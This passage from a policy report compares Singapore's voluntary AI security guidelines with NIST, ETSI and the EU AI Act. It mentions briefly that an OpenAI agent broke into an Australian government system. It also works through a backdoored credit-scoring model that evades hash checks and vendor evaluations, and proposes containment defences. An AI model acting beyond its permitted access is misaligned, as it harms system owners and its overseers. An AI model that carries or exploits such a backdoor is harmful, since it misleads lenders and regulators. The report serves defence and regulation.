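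Under **NIST**'s general framework, the bank would do rather more planning. It would have a policy on third-party risks and a fallback in case the system failed. It would document its controls for the outside model, evaluate the system's security, and keep monitoring the model after launch. It would also test the scores for unfair bias, which CSA does not address.

The overlay outline is closer to the bank's problem. One of its examples is a system that screens job applicants, which is similar to a credit scorer because in both, a model ranks outsiders using input they supply. NIST proposes to include controls for the origin and authenticity of components and the integrity of software. The list is unfinished, but if these controls stay in the final text, the bank could record what it did for each one and when.

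**ETSI** gives the bank the clearest instructions. It treats the bank as a system operator, and also as a developer if the bank retrains the model on its customers' data. The bank has to investigate the vendor, assess the risks of the outside component, rerun the model's evaluations and test the system before using it. If the model is poorly documented or secured, the bank has to justify its choice in writing, share that justification with the staff who use the system, and add controls to compensate.

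An assessor could then ask for the report on the vendor, the risk assessment, the test results, any written justification and the logs. A missing item would clearly show a failure to conform. This is an advantage over CSA's approach, particularly for a customer or regulator who cannot inspect the model directly.

The bank could do all of this and still miss the backdoor. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file is altered. If the bank's copy has the same hash as the vendor's, nobody altered it on the way. But here the attacker tampered with the model before the vendor obtained it, so the vendor calculated its hash from a file that already contained the backdoor, and the hashes match. Rerunning the vendor's evaluations would reveal the backdoor only if a test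 case happened to contain the trigger.

As a more robust defence, Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted part of the system and limiting the damage it can do. The bank could keep its old scoring method running and send an application to a loan officer whenever the two scores are far apart. It could also cap the size of automatically approved loans. Neither measure requires the bank to find the backdoor. A bank following CSA's advice could adopt both, although CSA would leave it to decide whether they were worthwhile.

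## How do the EU's binding rules differ, and does voluntary guidance change practice?

CSA lets banks choose whether to protect against a compromised credit-scoring model, but the European Union's AI Act makes this protection a legal duty and sets fines for companies that neglect it. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the duty for credit scoring until December 2027, so for now the Act leaves a bank in Frankfurt in much the same position as one in Singapore.

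### The cybersecurity duties in the AI Act

Article 15 of the Act covers *high-risk* systems. Some are high-risk because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and others because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, they must also have measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, input designed to cause the model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

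These are nearly the same threats as CSA's four forms of adversarial machine learning, since inference and extraction are both attacks on confidentiality. An engineer who has worked through the Companion Guide would therefore be prepared for most of them. The guide would probably also be more useful day to day, because Article 15 has no catalogue of controls.

Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A *deployer*, which uses the system, has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and keeping logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The law firm Cooley notes that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, which would include a Singaporean vendor with European customers.

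Article 15 would require the vendor of the bank's credit-scoring system to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to tampering with the outside model underlying the system. The vendor would have to judge which precautions suited the risk, because the article does not prescribe a particular test for hidden backdoors.

The vendor would also assess its own compliance, because most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, don't require an outside assessor to approve the system before it goes on sale. The vendor writes technical documentation that covers the system's cybersecurity measures, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. Authorities can demand the documents later, and they can fine a vendor that has not met its duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.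 A vendor could still sign the declaration carelessly, but it would be taking a legal risk that users of CSA's Guidelines don't face if they apply them carelessly.

Article 55 applies to far fewer companies. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models with *systemic risk*, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could affect society widely. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Physical security matters because a thief who copies a model's parameters can run it without the provider's safeguards.

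The maximum fine is again €15 million or 3% of turnover. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that do not sign it must still show the European Commission by other means that they comply.

CSA's Guidelines have no equivalent to Article 55 because they address the organisations that adopt AI. A Singaporean company that builds a chatbot on a model covered by Article 55 may benefit from the developer's duties under that article, but it cannot enforce them.

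### Which duties apply in December 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. *Industry Updates*, from the newsletter openmatter, notes that the EU kept this enforcement date when it postponed other parts of the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

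Article 15 does not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI inside regulated products, it postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

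Unfinished standards were one reason for the delay. Under the Act, a provider that follows a *harmonised standard* is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards, but they missed their original deadline. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, explains that the postponement is meant to allow time to put the standards, official guidelines and national authorities in place before enforcement begins. In July, the law firm Paul Weiss reported that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft.

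ETSI's EN 304 223 does not fill the gap, because the Commission did not request it for this purpose. A vendor that conforms to it has good evidence of careful work but no presumption of compliance with Article 15.

Until harmonised standards exist, the "appropriate" level of cybersecurity in Article 15 is nearly as open to interpretation as CSA's advice. But vendors in the EU will eventually have to defend their interpretation to an authority, which gives them a reason to write it down.

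### The argument in Singapore's parliament

Singapore's government has explained its preference for guidance mainly in replies to members of parliament. The replies come from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which manages CSA. Most concern AI in general or AI agents, but the reasoning also applies to the Guidelines.

MDDI (2026) gave the fullest defence on 7 July 2026, when it answered Alex Yeo's question about which risk factors or thresholds would justify regulating a high-risk use of AI. It said this depends on how an organisation uses the technology, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures work. It also said existing legislation addresses "many AI risks". For example, employers that use AI to choose staff will have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act, and the police can act against AI-enabled scams under the Online Criminal Harms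 Act. Where existing law has fallen short, the government has passed narrow new laws, such as one against manipulated content depicting election candidates.

MDDI also said that guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators "useful feedback as they consider future policies".

The argument from existing law works best when AI causes an old harm in a new way, such as unfair hiring, which is unlawful whether a manager or a model makes the decision. The argument is less convincing for AI security, because none of the laws in the July reply would require a company to check a model for a backdoor. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to protect personal data, so it could apply if an attacker extracted customers' records from a model. But the backdoor in the bank's credit scorer leaks no records and only gives some applicants a better score than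 they deserve.

The feedback argument is reasonable, but it depends on regulators finding out what happens. Nobody has to tell CSA whether they use the Guidelines, which controls they chose or whether those controls stopped an attack. CSA can learn from consultations and surveys, but companies that ignored the advice are probably the least likely to volunteer that information.

Sylvia Lim had raised the opposing concern with the ministry two months earlier. Her questions were about the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, a separate voluntary document on the responsible use of agents. She asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors, and how the ministry would ensure "meaningful human accountability" when nobody had to tell the public they were dealing with an agent.

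In its answer of 6 May, MDDI (2026) described the framework's recommendations, including human review of high-stakes or irreversible actions and telling users when they are dealing with an agent. It said the government would watch how different sectors used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would trigger a change.

That answer is defensible because agents are changing quickly, and a threshold that looked sensible in May might have been out of date by December. But without a threshold, a company cannot tell how long it has to prepare, and members of parliament have no agreed test for deciding whether the voluntary approach has failed.

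#### What changed by October

The government's language became firmer in September and October 2026, although less than the headlines suggested. In September, Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of MDDI, raised the idea of regulating AI safety, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). On 6 October, in reply to questions in Parliament, she said Singapore was still studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses. The questions followed a June incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government system.

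The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" its frameworks for more autonomous systems, as AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026) reports. The review was still under way a year after MDDI (2025) used the same words when Andre Low asked for the government's specific plan to regulate AI agents.

Alex Yam asked Tan whether AI developers had to notify the authorities promptly of such incidents. OpenAI had discovered the Australian breach in August but told the authorities there only weeks later. Tan welcomed companies taking responsibility, but said the onus was on Singapore and its own organisations to take precautions. He added that the government would keep reviewing the rules on reporting incidents.

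Incident reporting is one of the clearest practical differences between Singapore's guidelines and the EU's rules. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents, so European authorities do not have to rely on voluntary disclosure. However, the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as serious harm to health or property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that exposed some files but did little other damage might not qualify.

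Singapore followed up mostly with more guidance. On 14 October its media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, announced a guide to testing agents and a taskforce that will publish advice in the first half of 2027. It also announced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, which has accredited five firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). The scheme could help customers find competent outside testers, but it does not require anyone to hire one.

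### What organisations do with official advice

The best evidence on how Singaporean organisations respond to CSA's advice comes from its surveys of general cybersecurity. CSA polled 2,036 organisations for the first survey between May and August 2023, more than a year before it published the Guidelines, so the results provide historical background. They cover familiar precautions such as backups and software updates, which are easier to understand and buy than protection against a poisoned model.

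CSA (2024) found that organisations had adopted, on average, about 70% of the essential measures in each of five categories: knowing their assets, protecting them, updating software, backing up data and responding to incidents. But only one in three had fully implemented at least three of the five categories. CSA considered partial adoption inadequate. A company that updates nine of its ten servers can still be attacked through the tenth.

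The 70% figure also does not show how much official advice contributed. Some companies would have backed up their data without it, perhaps because they had lost some before. The survey gives clearer evidence that organisations can know about a scheme without acting on it. Three-quarters of those surveyed knew about CSA's two certification marks, Cyber Essentials and Cyber Trust. Yet by March 2024, about two years after the launch, CSA counted only just over 180 organisations nationwide with the first mark and 60 with the second.

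CSA also asked why organisations had not adopted measures. Businesses gave these reasons most often:

| Reason | Share of businesses |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or experience | 59% |
| Thought an attack on them was unlikely | 46% |
| Lack of manpower or resources | 39% |
| Low return on investment | 36% |
| Lack of budget | 31% |

Guidance mainly addresses the first of these. A clear explanation of data poisoning might also persuade a manager that the threat is real, but the organisation would still need an engineer to deal with it.

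Complacency also persists. *Singapore firms snap up cyber insurance, but coverage gaps persist* (Young, 2026) reports that the broker Marsh placed 231 cyber policies in Singapore in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 47 in 2025. But Marsh's Asia cyber leader said the vast majority of clients bought less cover than their largest probable loss, and that firms generally underestimate how much an attack could cost.

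CSA has published a 2025 edition of the survey, listed on its *Cybersecurity Health Report of Organisations* page. Like the first, it measures general cybersecurity rather than AI security. Young reports that almost nine in ten of the organisations CSA surveyed had at least one cyber incident in 2025, compared with just over eight in ten in the 2023 survey. Attacks have become cheaper, and companies that monitor their systems better notice more incidents, so the rise does not show that CSA's advice failed.

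#### Voluntary schemes that became law

Governments have sometimes based compulsory rules on an earlier voluntary scheme. In 2018 the UK published a voluntary code of thirteen guidelines for makers of internet-connected consumer devices. ETSI later turned the code into a European standard, much as it did with the British AI code. Since April 2024, British law has required manufacturers to follow rules based on the first three guidelines, which cover default passwords, reporting of vulnerabilities and how long a device will receive security updates.

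Singapore has done something similar with its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which rates the security of smart devices and is voluntary for most of them. All home routers sold in the country must meet the scheme's second level by the end of 2027.

British lawmakers chose a few requirements that an inspector can check, such as a ban on universal default passwords. Most of CSA's fourteen AI guidelines can't be checked this way. For example, "Consider security when choosing a model" would be almost impossible to enforce as written. If Singapore wants to base later rules on the Guidelines, it will have to pick out the testable parts, such as keeping an inventory of AI assets or having an incident plan, and write the rest more precisely.

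### How advice gains force without an AI law

Some of this is already happening through the two certification marks, to which CSA added AI security in April 2025. Cyber Essentials, the simpler mark, now covers AI tools that employees use but their company didn't provide. Cyber Trust, which is based on an organisation's own risk profile, includes a scenario in which an attacker uses malicious prompts to manipulate a language model.

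Tan told Parliament in October about an employee of the food company Bee Cheng Hiang who used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed the addresses of more than 95,000 customers. No attacker was involved, so the incident would fall outside CSA's Guidelines. A company that knew which AI tools its staff used would have had a better chance of checking the script first.

The marks are voluntary for most organisations, but any that want one must satisfy an assessor. CSA (2026) describes the marks' AI requirements as mandatory. It also says more than 800 organisations had at least one Cyber Essentials certification by early 2026. That is over four times the 2024 figure, though a tiny share of the country's businesses. The total includes organisations certified before April 2025, so it does not show how many have met the AI requirements.

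Subsidies may explain some of the growth. CSA pays up to 70% of the cost of cybersecurity consultants for eligible small and medium-sized firms. In 2024 it estimated that the Cyber Essentials measures would cost a small organisation about S$1,800 to S$4,500 after subsidies. The estimate predates the mark's coverage of AI, but it suggests that a subsidised consultant could deal with three of the obstacles in the survey: knowledge, manpower and budget.

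Public contracts could be a stronger incentive. CSA (2025) said it was assessing whether to require organisations with access to sensitive data to hold a mark before they could obtain a licence or bid for government work. Under that requirement, a software company that sells mainly to ministries would have little choice but to get one.

Banks have a different reason to take advice seriously. Their supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it judges how risky a bank is. The bank with the credit-scoring system would therefore probably pay more attention to non-binding advice from MAS than to the same advice from CSA.

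Singapore comes closest to a legal duty with critical information infrastructure. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Act that took effect on 31 October 2025 expanded the scope of risk management for its owners (Baker McKenzie, 2026). On 5 May 2026, CSA wrote to the owners' boards about AI-enabled threats. MDDI (2026) told Parliament the same day that CSA was reviewing the owners' obligations and could direct and enforce action under the Act. It also listed five priorities for organisations, including governing their own use of AI, for which it recommended the Addendum, then still a draft.

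CSA also requires every infrastructure owner to obtain the Cyber Trust mark by the end of 2027. The requirement covers the owner's wider business as well as the designated critical systems, which the Act already regulated. The mark's AI security requirements will be compulsory for these companies, although the Guidelines will remain voluntary.

The deadline falls within weeks of Article 15 taking effect for credit scoring in the EU. Cyber Trust assesses how an organisation manages its security, while Article 15 sets requirements for each high-risk system. A power company could therefore earn the mark with sound risk management and still run a forecasting model that nobody had tested for tampering.
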